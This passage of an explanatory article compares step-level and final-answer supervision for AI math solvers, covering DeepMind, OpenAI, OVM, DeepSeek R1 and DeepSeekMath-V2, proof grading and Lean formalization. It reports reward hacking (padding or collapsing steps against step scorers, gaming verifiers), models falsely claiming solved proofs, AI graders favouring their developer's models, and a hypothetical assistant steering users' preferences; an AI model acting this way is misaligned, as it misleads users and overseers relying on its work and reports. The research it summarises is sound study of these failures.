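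Their test also graded the chosen solution only by its final answer, so picking the flawed solution in the example above would have counted as a success. The step scorer probably did choose solutions with sounder reasoning, since it was trained to look for that, but the researchers did not report a measure equivalent to DeepMind's reasoning error.

The nearest thing to a test of the solver is in the older experiment. Besides the results with 96 samples, Uesato and colleagues report the error when each solver answers once, always choosing its most likely next word:

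| Solver's training | Final-answer error, one attempt |
|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 41.1% |
| Then reinforcement from final answers | 35.0% |
| Then reinforcement from the step scorer | 34.4% |
| Then reinforcement from the outcome scorer | 31.2% |

The solver trained with step rewards was 0.6 points more accurate than the one trained on final answers directly, a difference of 8 of the 1,319 test problems. It was 3.2 points less accurate than the one trained with the outcome scorer, a difference of about 42 problems. The tax is therefore slightly negative or modestly positive, depending on the baseline. The step scorer had few labels to learn from. The researchers also chose the best of five training rounds for each solver by its error on the test set, which makes small differences even less reliable. DeepSeek later tried step rewards while developing R1 and reported that the attempt failed.

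The 78.2% also required 1,860 solutions per problem, and few users would pay for that many. Each method chose from the same solutions, so this doesn't bias the comparison. But the step scorer's lead grew with the number of samples, so a system that drew only a handful would gain less from using the step scorer.

### Two scorers with different training data

OpenAI's main comparison varied the training data as well as the kind of label. The step scorer learned from PRM800K, which consists mostly of convincing wrong solutions. The outcome scorer learned from 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem, a set more than ten times as large and with no solutions in common. Lightman and colleagues wanted to make each scorer as good as they could. Adding the PRM800K solutions to the outcome scorer's data didn't improve that scorer.

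To isolate the effect of the labels, they ran a second experiment with small models, which had used about 200 times less computing in their initial training. Paying people to label everything again would have cost too much, so the large step scorer stood in for them. For each set of solutions, the researchers trained three small scorers that differed only in their labels:

- The first had a label for each step up to the first mistake, from the large scorer.
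- The second had one label for the whole solution, also from the large scorer, which marked a solution correct only if every step passed.
- The third had one label for the whole solution, from a check of the final answer.

The scorer with step labels was the best at choosing among 500 solutions at every amount of training data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The second scorer came next, and the third came last.

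The gap between the second and third scorers comes from solutions like the flawed one above, which the answer check labels as correct. The gap between the first and second comes from knowing where the mistake is. Lightman and colleagues think the second scorer is the fairer baseline, because MATH's short answers make it unusually common for flawed solutions to reach the right answer, but they leave readers to decide. The third scorer is the realistic alternative for a developer who has an answer key but no large step scorer.

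This experiment answers the objection about different data well, but its labels came from a much more capable model. A small scorer trained on them acquires some of the large model's mathematical knowledge, and step labels pass on more of it than a single verdict does. The result therefore shows that detailed labels from a good judge help, but it is weaker evidence about labels from tired or mistaken people.

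Lightman and colleagues also used it to explain why DeepMind had found so little difference in final answers. In their curves, a small amount of step labelling does about as well as a large amount of outcome labelling, and step labels do better only as their number grows. DeepMind had step labels for 1,560 solutions, while OpenAI had them for about 75,000.

### What the labels cost

The step labels are a development tax in Leike's sense, which the accuracy figures don't include. If a label took 30 seconds on average, which is a guess, the 1,085,590 labels would have taken about 9,000 hours, or five years of full-time work for one person. The outcome labels took almost no work because MATH has an answer key.

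The researchers had two replies to this. First, the comparison changes when there is no answer key. Someone judging whether a whole solution is correct must then look for its first mistake anyway, so marking it takes little extra work. Second, developers can choose which solutions to label. In the small-model experiment, picking solutions at random took about 2.6 times as many labels to reach the same accuracy as picking convincing wrong ones. Retraining the model that did the picking as labels came in, as the main project had done, made the small-scale process unstable and brought no further gain.

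The first reply depends on people being able to follow the steps. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where a program can measure a layout's power consumption and area, but judging each decision would take detailed expert knowledge. On problems beyond the labellers' ability, step labels become expensive or unreliable.

### Scorers that learn from outcomes alone

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether outcome labels were sufficient after all. They focused mainly on guided decoding, in which the solver proposes several next steps, a scorer rates the partial solutions, and the solver continues only from the best.

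An outcome scorer has an advantage at predicting whether a partial solution will succeed. During training, every partial solution carries the label of the final answer it led to, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Suppose ten training solutions share the same opening and seven of them end correctly. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average label, 0.7, which is the chance of success from that point. Yu and colleagues prove this in general and call such a scorer a value model. A step scorer instead estimates whether the work so far is correct, not whether it will lead to a right answer.

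The difference matters in the Game of 24, where the solver must combine four numbers into 24 by arithmetic. With 1, 1, 4 and 6, one answer is 4 × 6 × 1 × 1. Starting with 1 + 1 = 2 is correct, but no combination of 2, 4 and 6 makes 24. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a second scorer that rewarded a step only if it was both correct and helpful. All the scorers and solvers were built on Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. For guided decoding, the table shows the best setting for each scorer.

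| Task and use of the scorer | Outcome scorer | Step scorer | Step scorer, helpful steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, choosing among 20 solutions | 65.5% | 66.4% | 66.6% |
| GSM8K, choosing among 100 solutions | 71.9% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| GSM8K, guiding 20 solutions | 69.0% | 69.6% | 71.3% |
| GSM8K, guiding 100 solutions | 73.8% | 72.2% | 74.9% |
| Game of 24, choosing among 100 solutions | 95.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
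| Game of 24, guiding 20 solutions | 78.7% | 53.3% | 78.7% |
| Game of 24, guiding 100 solutions | 98.3% | 88.7% | 96.7% |

The outcome scorer was a much better guide than the ordinary step scorer on the Game of 24 and about as good on GSM8K. The scorer for helpful steps was the best guide on GSM8K, by one to two points. Outcome supervision needed only the 7,473 final answers in GSM8K's training set, while the step scorers needed about 2.6 million judgements, 350 times as many. GPT-4 made these judgements, and the budget would not have covered paying people for that many.

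Those judgements may have held the step scorers back. On a sample of 116 solutions, GPT-4 agreed with human labellers about 86% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another about 89% of the time. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that outcome supervision may need a much larger dataset, which fits OpenAI's explanation that the number of step labels decides the result. GSM8K is also the dataset on which DeepMind found little difference. Correct steps in GSM8K are nearly always helpful, and the labels for the two kinds of step scorer agreed 98.6% of the time, against 56.9% in the Game of 24.

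They attribute the outcome scorer's strength at choosing among finished solutions to solutions with wrong intermediate steps but right final answers. They found such solutions in the Game of 24, where the step scorers rejected them and the outcome scorer accepted them and gained accuracy. They suspect the same thing happened on GSM8K with 100 samples. To that extent, the step scorers' lower accuracy is a real legibility tax, since it comes from rejecting right answers that a reader who checked the working would also have had to reject. Whether losing those answers matters depends on whether anyone reads the working.

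### Whether step labels are needed in principle

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) examine theoretically whether outcome labels contain less of what a learner needs than step labels do. They model a solution as a series of H steps, each of which earns a reward, and outcome supervision reveals only the total. Their method looks for the step rewards whose sums best match the totals in the data, then uses them as if they had come with the data.

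The obvious danger is that errors cancel, as they did in the equation above. The method could rate one step too high and another too low and still get the total right. Jia and colleagues show that this can't happen often when many solutions pass through the same intermediate situation. If the method overrated a common opening, the total would be wrong for most of the different endings that followed it. For a new solver π, their main theorem bounds the error in its estimated performance, with high probability, by a constant times

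H^1.5 × √( C × log(|R|/δ) / N ).

N is the number of solutions in the data, |R| is the number of reward functions considered, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. C measures how much the new solver differs from the one that wrote the data, as the largest ratio between how often each makes a given move in a given situation. Standard guarantees for learning from step rewards also contain C, so outcome supervision is no harder except for a factor that grows as a power of H. Jia and colleagues infer that any gap between the two in experiments "likely stems from algorithmic limitations rather than inherent statistical difficulties".

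That factor may not be small. For a given error, the upper bound on the data needed grows with the cube of H, which is 1,000 for a ten-step solution. The real requirement may be much lower, but "no harder" in this sense is compatible with the kind of advantage OpenAI measured.

A second difficulty is that a language model's situation is all the text so far, so two solutions with different openings never reach the same situation. Jia and colleagues make this point when they discuss a related training method. C then becomes a ratio between the probabilities of whole solutions. If the new solver is twice as likely as the old one to write each of ten steps, C is 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024. The comparison with step rewards still holds, because their guarantee depends on the same ratio, but both guarantees are weak when C is this large.

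The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards people care about. If the only reward is 1 for a right final answer, the theorem is about getting right answers, and the flawed route to x = 5 earns as much as the sound one. If the rewards are for correct steps, checking the final answer doesn't reveal their sum. Either way, the theorem doesn't cover reasoning errors in solutions with right answers, where step-like feedback mattered most at DeepMind.

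Jia and colleagues show how to make step rewards without human labels when the solver can continue from any point. The reward for a step is how much it changes the chance of finishing correctly, which a developer can estimate by letting the solver complete the solution many times. They prove that training on this reward leads to the same best solver as training on outcomes. Using the chance of success itself as the reward, as some developers do, can lead to a worse solver. The method removes most of the cost of labelling, but its rewards measure progress towards the right answer, so a step that no reader could follow would earn a high reward if it made a correct answer more likely.

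### Beyond mathematics

It may be unusually easy to keep the tax small or avoid it in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues point out that a wrong step in a calculation usually ruins the answer, so rewarding right answers already discourages wrong steps, and an outcome scorer ends up behaving like a step scorer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can raise the score. Their example is an assistant that gets higher satisfaction ratings by steering its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. A person judging each action would mark the steering down, and the assistant would lose the ratings it had gained that way. Process supervision would therefore carry a positive tax when measured by those ratings, although users would be better served.

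## From final answers to graded proofs: DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model of January 2025 in mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, with an added reward for keeping its working in one language. DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, learned to write proofs using rewards from a model that graded the whole argument.

### A reward that ignores the working

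Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first describe R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that they trained by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model with 671 billion parameters. They skipped the usual first stage, in which a model imitates worked solutions, because they suspected that human examples would stop the solver from finding better ways to reason. In mathematics, they used the standard 1-or-0 reward for the final answer and added a format reward of equal weight for putting the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another.

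A commentator quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, which covers the work's publication in *Nature*, says people's reading preferences are subjective and so make a poorer basis for a reward than mathematics does. Any reward for readable working has the same problem.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each attempt relative to others at the same question. R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question, and GRPO subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right and all follow the format, each right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A right attempt that switches between methods and languages gets the same +1.73 as a clear one.

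R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American invitational contest with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its written reasoning grew longer throughout, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. OpenAI's solver trained only for correctness had similarly begun solving each problem several times.

R1 still wrote long chains of thought, averaging 8,793 tokens on 366 problems from 2024 competitions and more than 18,000 on the hardest. A person would need perhaps half an hour to read the average chain, while OpenAI's judges had 45 seconds. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read because it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. Guo and colleagues think this may be because the base model's training text was mostly in those two languages.

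### Why DeepSeek dropped step scores

DeepSeek also tried a reward model that scores individual steps, and gives three reasons it didn't work well. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough by hand. Third, the solver learns to exploit the scorer (reward hacking), and retraining the scorer to keep up takes more computation. Guo and colleagues present this as their experience and say it does not imply that such methods can't produce good reasoning models.

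DeepSeek's experience is compatible with OpenAI's 2023 result, because DeepSeek trained its solver against its scorer. Lightman and colleagues kept their solver fixed, so it had no opportunity to learn the scorer's mistakes.

*Stop Summation* (2025) describes such exploits in practice. One common method rewards a solution with the sum of its step scores, so harmless extra steps add reward. In a hypothetical case, four sound steps at 0.9 each earn 3.6, while ten vague remarks about how to proceed, at 0.5 each, earn 5.0. The solver in the experiment, which the researchers compare to an armchair general, similarly wrote more "thinking" steps and fewer of the solution steps that could be wrong.

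Another version compared each step's reward with an average taken from the group's other solutions. This favoured solutions with few steps. If two solutions each earn a total reward of 2 and the comparison subtracts 0.5 per step, a two-step solution keeps 1 and a four-step solution keeps 0. The solver eventually put its whole solution into a single step, which left no separate steps to check.

The researchers recommend "min-form" credit, which replaces the sum with a minimum. They also added a reward for right final answers, which helped. Even then, in a run that doubled the weight of the step scores, training collapsed at step 365, and reward and accuracy fell sharply. That run's solver had 7 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to a model of R1's size, but it matches the kind of failure DeepSeek reported.

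DeepSeek did use a learned reward model elsewhere in R1's training, to make R1 more helpful in general conversation. When this training went on too long, the reward kept rising while R1's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek therefore used the reward model only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

The helpfulness model also scored only the summary that R1 writes after its reasoning, to limit interference with the reasoning. Kim and Lee proposed testing a similar arrangement, in which one model reasons in private and then writes for a reader. But R1 doesn't provide that test for mathematics, because DeepSeek built the helpfulness model's training data entirely from questions that needed no extended reasoning.

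### The price of keeping to one language

To make R1's working more readable, DeepSeek went back to the base model and first trained it on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a natural, conversational style. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward for right answers and a new language-consistency reward:

number of words in the target language ÷ total number of words.

A solution earns an extra 0.95 if 380 of the 400 words in its chain of thought are in the target language. A right answer earns 1, so when the target language is English, a wrong answer reasoned entirely in English earns no more than a right answer reasoned entirely in Chinese.

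Guo and colleagues measured the effect of the language reward on a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, that had learned from R1's outputs. When trained without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more. With the reward, its language stayed consistent, its mathematics scores were comparable, and its coding scores were slightly lower. The researchers call this "a slight degradation in model performance" and accept it for the sake of more readable text.

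This is a small legibility tax, and the comparison behind it is better than most because both versions had the same starting point and the same reward for correctness. But the researchers plot the scores without stating the size of the loss, and the model was about a hundredth of R1's size. They also call the output more readable without describing any test with readers. A chain of thought written entirely in English would earn a language reward of 1 even if every step were wrong. The experiment therefore gives a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by rewarding consistent language, but it doesn't measure how much easier the solutions became to check.

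Guo and colleagues suspect that R1 does better in the two languages that dominate its training text, and it sometimes reasons in English about a question asked in a third. A solver made to reason in one of its weaker languages could lose more accuracy than this test measured.

Comparing R1 with R1-Zero would give a much larger estimate of the accuracy loss. The middle columns in this table are for intermediate versions of R1.

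| Test | R1-Zero | After the conversational examples | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school Olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| MATH (500 problems) | 95.9% | 94.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

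R1 scored 9.3 points lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese Olympiad and 4.3 points lower on the science questions, but higher on the other three tests, including by 15.9 points in programming. The two models differ in their examples, rewards and amount of training, so we can't attribute any of these gaps to readability alone. The version in the second column started from the base model and had only imitated examples, so its low scores are not a drop from R1-Zero's level either. Guo and colleagues attribute its weakness to the small number of examples.

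### Good answers and bad proofs

Final-answer training made R1 very good at contests that grade only the answer. It averaged 143.7 out of 150 on the 2024 AMC 12 and 11.3 out of 15 on the 2025 AIME. Qualification for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is based on the AMC score plus ten times the AIME score. R1's total is 256.7, above the qualifying mark of 251.5.

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested R1 and ten other reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, which requires proofs. Each model attempted every problem four times. Four experts with experience of national Olympiad teams or team selection marked the proofs, with two experts assigned to each problem. Each problem was worth 7 points, for a maximum total of 42.

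| Model | Experts' score | Score from o4-mini | Score from o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

The original R1 got 2 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%, and among their 168 solutions only one earned full marks. The newer R1 did best, at 30%, but DeepSeek released it after the problems were public, so they may have been in its training data. Among the models released before then, only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 5%.

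Harder problems must account for part of the drop from the AIME, but the markers' notes suggest that training on final answers also contributed. Models often checked a pattern on a few small cases and then asserted that it always held, which may be enough to get a numerical answer but is not a proof. On problem 5, QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the conditions, then put only 2 in a box as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame the training method, which trains a model to give a single boxed answer to every problem.

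The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Human contestants usually know when they have failed, but the researchers noted only o3 admitting failure, in two attempts at problem 2. The experts read only the finished write-up, so each model could reason at length in private first. Even so, models whose training had rewarded the final answer didn't produce sound proofs.

The last two columns of the table show the scores given by AI models, which had the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked script. o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points, about 22 times the experts' score, and ranked QwQ first. The researchers think QwQ did well because it often wrote simpler solutions that the automatic marker could interpret more easily. o4-mini came closer to the experts but favoured solutions from OpenAI, its own developer.

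By spring 2026, scores on the next USAMO were far higher. MathArena, an evaluation project run by ETH Zurich, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 95.24%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). A jury of three AI models marked the solutions, to counter models' tendency to overrate their own work.

That makes the comparison with the 2025 expert marks uncertain, although lenient marking alone can't easily explain such a large gain. GPT-5.4 scored the equivalent of 40 points out of 42. If the jury had doubled its true score, that score would still be 20, compared with 12.6 for the best model a year earlier. Claude Opus 4.6's score, halved in the same way, would be about 10. We also can't tell from the scores how the developers trained these models, or whether answer rewards had become sufficient or proof rewards had replaced them.

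### A grader that has to justify its criticisms

Rewarding proofs requires a better grader than the ones Petrov and colleagues tried. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one that works without a reference solution, because open problems have none. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a DeepSeek model write and repeatedly revise proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound argument with minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0.

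The verifier writes an analysis that lists the problems it finds and ends with a score. In training, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the expert's. If the expert's score was 0.5 and the verifier's was 1, the reward was 0.5. The analysis also had to be in the right format.

A verifier can get this reward in full by giving a flawed proof 0, even if the error it describes doesn't exist. An author who tried to repair the proof would be working on the wrong line, and a reader could not trust any of the criticism.

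DeepSeek closed the loophole by training a second checker, called a meta-verifier, to judge the analyses. Mathematicians marked a set of analyses on whether the reported errors were real and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those marks. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so a correct score supported by an invented error could receive no reward. The meta-verifier's average mark for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss in the accuracy of the scores. The verifier was trained to raise that mark, however, so the true gain in quality may be smaller.

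### Rewarding the solver for admitting errors

Shao and colleagues then trained a solver against this verifier. They had noticed that a solver asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Their solution was to make the self-assessment part of the reward. After each proof, the solver writes an analysis in the verifier's format and gives itself a score. The total reward is

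0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the self-analysis).

The accuracy term uses the same formula as before, one minus the distance between the two scores, and the verifier judges the quality of the self-analysis. If that quality gets full marks, the possible rewards include these:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Solver's score for itself | Reward |
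|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting that a proof has failed earns a small reward and bluffing earns none, but a model does best by finding and fixing the errors before it submits the proof. The models in Petrov and colleagues' test had been trained with rewards that gave no credit for admitting failure, so they lost nothing by claiming success.

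The self-score still doesn't express doubt very well. If a solver believes its proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, it earns 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 on average from the self-assessment by claiming 1, and always earns 0.12 by claiming 0.5. The reward favours the more likely extreme over a middle score.

In each round, DeepSeek trains the verifier first and then the solver, starting from the verifier's weights, so one network ends up doing both jobs. This resembles iterative Goodharting, the version of OpenAI's game without a sneaky role. OpenAI trained its verifiers with an answer key, but DeepSeek needed someone to grade the new proofs.

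Mathematicians did this at first, and DeepSeek gradually automated it:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports an error, the model makes several checks of whether the error is real, and a majority decides.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no reported error survives the check, the proof gets 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining cases or sends them to experts.

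This works because confirming an error someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human marking, and Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgement. The method fails when every analysis misses a flaw, because the proof then gets a 1 and the next verifier learns to accept the same flaw. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that, on a set of logic puzzles, models trained with automatic checkers can satisfy a checker without solving the intended task.

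In OpenAI's game, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. DeepSeek's verifier and solver are the same network, and the system still improved. The two results don't conflict, because the training methods differ in many ways, but DeepSeek's result shows that a smaller verifier isn't always necessary.

### Half a million checks for one proof

DeepSeek's headline results come from a search that uses the final model as both solver and verifier. For each problem, the model writes 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, 4,096 in all. The search keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with 8 of its analyses, preferring those that report errors. The model writes a revised proof from each pair, which makes 512 new proofs per round. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. If every revised proof also gets 64 analyses, a problem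 that runs all 16 rounds needs about half a million analyses.

Mathematicians then marked the highest-scoring proof for each problem. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It solved four problems and part of a fifth from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, also enough for gold. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90.

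Repeating the check 64 times works well if the checks are independent. A subtle error that each analysis has only a 10% chance of catching would then escape all 64 with probability 0.9^64, or about 0.1%. Repetition helps much less if the model has a blind spot, because every analysis then misses the same error. The evidence against serious blind spots comes from the experts' marks. Shao and colleagues report that the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and that on the others the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. This is encouraging for soundness, but it covers only a few dozen competition problems.

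The evidence from settings that use less compute is weaker because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs. On 91 problems at the level of the Chinese national high-school league, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category with single attempts. But the verifier may favour the style of proof it trained the solver to write, much as o4-mini favoured OpenAI's. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Olympiad, scores improved as the solver had more chances to revise its proof, up to eight attempts in all, but the same verifier assigned those scores.

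### Whether a proof can have a legibility tax

The legibility tax is a loss of correct final answers, and a proof has no final answer separate from its argument. A proof with a gap doesn't prove the theorem, so training a solver to satisfy a sound verifier also trains it to be correct. DeepSeekMath-V2 therefore can't have a legibility tax in this sense, and DeepSeek's experiments compare it with other companies' systems, not with an otherwise identical model trained on final answers.

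The verifier and the meta-verifier also needed expert marking, which is a development tax in Leike's terms. Checking takes up most of the search, and even the starting pool has 64 analyses for every proof. However, anyone who wanted correct proofs without an expert available would need some kind of checking anyway. The solver may have become worse at questions that need only an answer, but DeepSeek evaluated it only on proofs.

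The marking scheme may add a small legibility tax of its own. A proof that is sound but omits details scores 0.5, the same as one with minor errors, so a solver that finds a correct argument for a hard theorem but can't fill in every step gets half credit. Whether this discourages good arguments depends on whether a mathematician could supply the missing steps, and the score doesn't distinguish omissions a reader can fill from those that hide a difficulty.

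A checkable proof can still be slow to check. The experts' marks show that people could judge these proofs, given enough time and expertise. OpenAI's study timed its judges, and a similar study of proofs would have to compare how long a mathematician takes to check a DeepSeekMath-V2 proof and one written by a person.

### Training a solver to mark its own answers

DeepSeek trained its models in both proving and checking, so its results can't separate the effects of the two. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested them separately in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They took Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and trained two copies of each on the same mathematics problems for 1,000 steps. They rewarded one copy for right answers and the other only for correctly judging whether its own answers were right. The second copy's training batches contained equal numbers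 of right and wrong answers and left out problems on which every attempt had failed.

The table gives average results over six tests, including MATH and the AIME.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy, answer training | Accuracy, self-checking training | Tokens, answer training | Tokens, self-checking training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
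| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The solvers that had practised only checking were about as accurate as the ones that had practised solving, and the largest wrote about a quarter as much text. Chen and colleagues think that a model that can tell when its solution is probably wrong wastes less text on pointless rechecking. They also tested how well each copy judged solutions from another model trained on R1's outputs. Self-checking raised the smallest model's accuracy in judging these solutions from 45.6% to 62.3%, while answer training raised it only to 46.0%. For the largest model, the two methods gave nearly equal results, at 69.5% and 68.8%.

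Some losses don't show in the averages. The 7-billion-parameter model that trained on checking scored lower than its twin on the 2025 AIME (11.7% against 18.1%) and on a set of AMC problems (59.7% against 65.3%), but higher on MATH, the 2024 AIME and a set of Olympiad problems. The AIME has only 15 questions a paper, so a difference of a few points there may be chance. All of these models are far weaker than R1.

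The labels that trained the checker came from the final answers, so this was not process supervision. The researchers measured accuracy and length, not whether anyone else could follow the result, so they did not measure a legibility tax either. Shorter working saves reading time, but it can also leave out a step the reader needs, as happened with Kim and Lee's missing addition.

Chen and colleagues then combined the two kinds of training, either by teaching a model to check before it learned to solve or by alternating between the two. Both methods beat answer training alone. DeepSeek had used a similar order, starting each new solver from the latest verifier's weights.

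## The same theorems proved in prose and in Lean

DeepSeekMath-V2 relied on a language model to judge its proofs, and a model can miss the same flaw on every reading. Lean avoids this weakness by checking each step mechanically. But the solver then has to write the proof in Lean's language, and models that can prove a theorem in prose often fail to prove it in Lean.

### One short proof, written twice

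A prose proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might start by defining an even number as twice some whole number. If m = 2a and n = 2b, then m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number.

The same theorem and proof in Lean look like this:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a : Nat, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b : Nat, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c : Nat, m + n = 2 * c := by
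  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement. They introduce two natural numbers, m and n, then two assumptions, hm and hn, and then the goal. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so hm is the assumption that m = 2a for some number a. The goal is to prove that m + n is twice some number c.

The last three lines are the proof. The first two of these unpack the assumptions into numbers a and b with m = 2a and n = 2b. The third supplies a + b as the number c and calls omega, an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic, to show that m + n = 2(a + b).

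Lean users call these instructions tactics. Lean tracks the open goals and the facts available for each, and the proof is complete when no goal remains. If a tactic doesn't apply, Lean reports an error at that point. As Jana, Kale and colleagues (2025) explain in *ProofBridge*, Lean also builds a full logical derivation in the background, and a small program called the kernel checks it. A faulty tactic therefore can't get a false theorem accepted.

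In Lean, the word "sorry" can stand in for a missing proof. Lean then accepts the claim provisionally, so people and models can test an outline before they fill it in. Benchmarks don't count a proof that still contains "sorry".

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, stresses that a translated statement can compile and even be proved, yet mean something different from the original problem.

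Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers, for example, stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The statement that a − b + b = a for all a and b is therefore false in Lean, because a = 2 and b = 3 give 3. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) lists this behaviour and missing assumptions among the common faults in statements that models write.

The opposite mistake makes a theorem too easy to prove. If someone added the assumption m < 0 to the theorem about even numbers, no natural number would satisfy it. Lean would then accept a proof of any conclusion, including that m + n is always 7.

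People leave out assumptions that other people fill in without noticing. One problem in the benchmark *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a proof that, for a closed, convex set C in a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space, every point of the space has a nearest point in C. This is false if C is empty, because the empty set is closed and convex but contains no points. A mathematician would assume that C is not empty, but the Lean version has to include this assumption, and the benchmark's experts added it.

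Checking for such problems takes skilled work. Pu and colleagues had experts draft each Lean statement, and three others independently translated it back into ordinary mathematics to see whether anything had changed. A statement needed two votes out of three to pass. This is a development tax in Leike's sense, but the work is needed only once for each theorem, however many proofs the solver attempts.

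Jana and colleagues tried to automate the check. Their system translates both the theorem and its proof from prose into Lean. They tested whether the translation compiled and whether the formal theorem was equivalent to the intended one, by having a model prove in Lean that each implied the other. On 244 competition problems, with 32 attempts at each, their system produced translations that compiled for about 4 more problems than the model they had started from, but it matched the intended meaning on about 76 more.

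Assuming a translation must compile to count as a match, for at least 72 problems the starting model produced theorems that compiled but none that passed the equivalence test. Some of those theorems may have been faithful, since the model could have failed to prove a true equivalence. Even so, comparing only compilation rates would have hidden most of the difference between the two systems.

### Why a correct argument doesn't survive translation

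A good test of where the difficulty lies is to give a model a correct proof and ask it only to translate the proof into Lean. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on Lean-IMO-Bench, their set of 60 Olympiad-style problems, half basic and half advanced, that experts had stated in Lean.

With 128 attempts at each problem and only the Lean statement to work from, the model proved six of the basic problems (20.0%) and one of the advanced ones (3.3%). Giving it a correct prose proof to follow hardly helped. The scores stayed the same, although the share of attempts that succeeded on the advanced problems rose from 0.2% to 0.8%.

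Kung and colleagues also cite Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model whose prose proofs human experts scored at 55.2% on the basic problems and 17.6% on the advanced ones. They conclude that mathematical reasoning is not the bottleneck. The 17.6% score is weak evidence for this, since the advanced problems were evidently hard in prose too. The translation test is better evidence.

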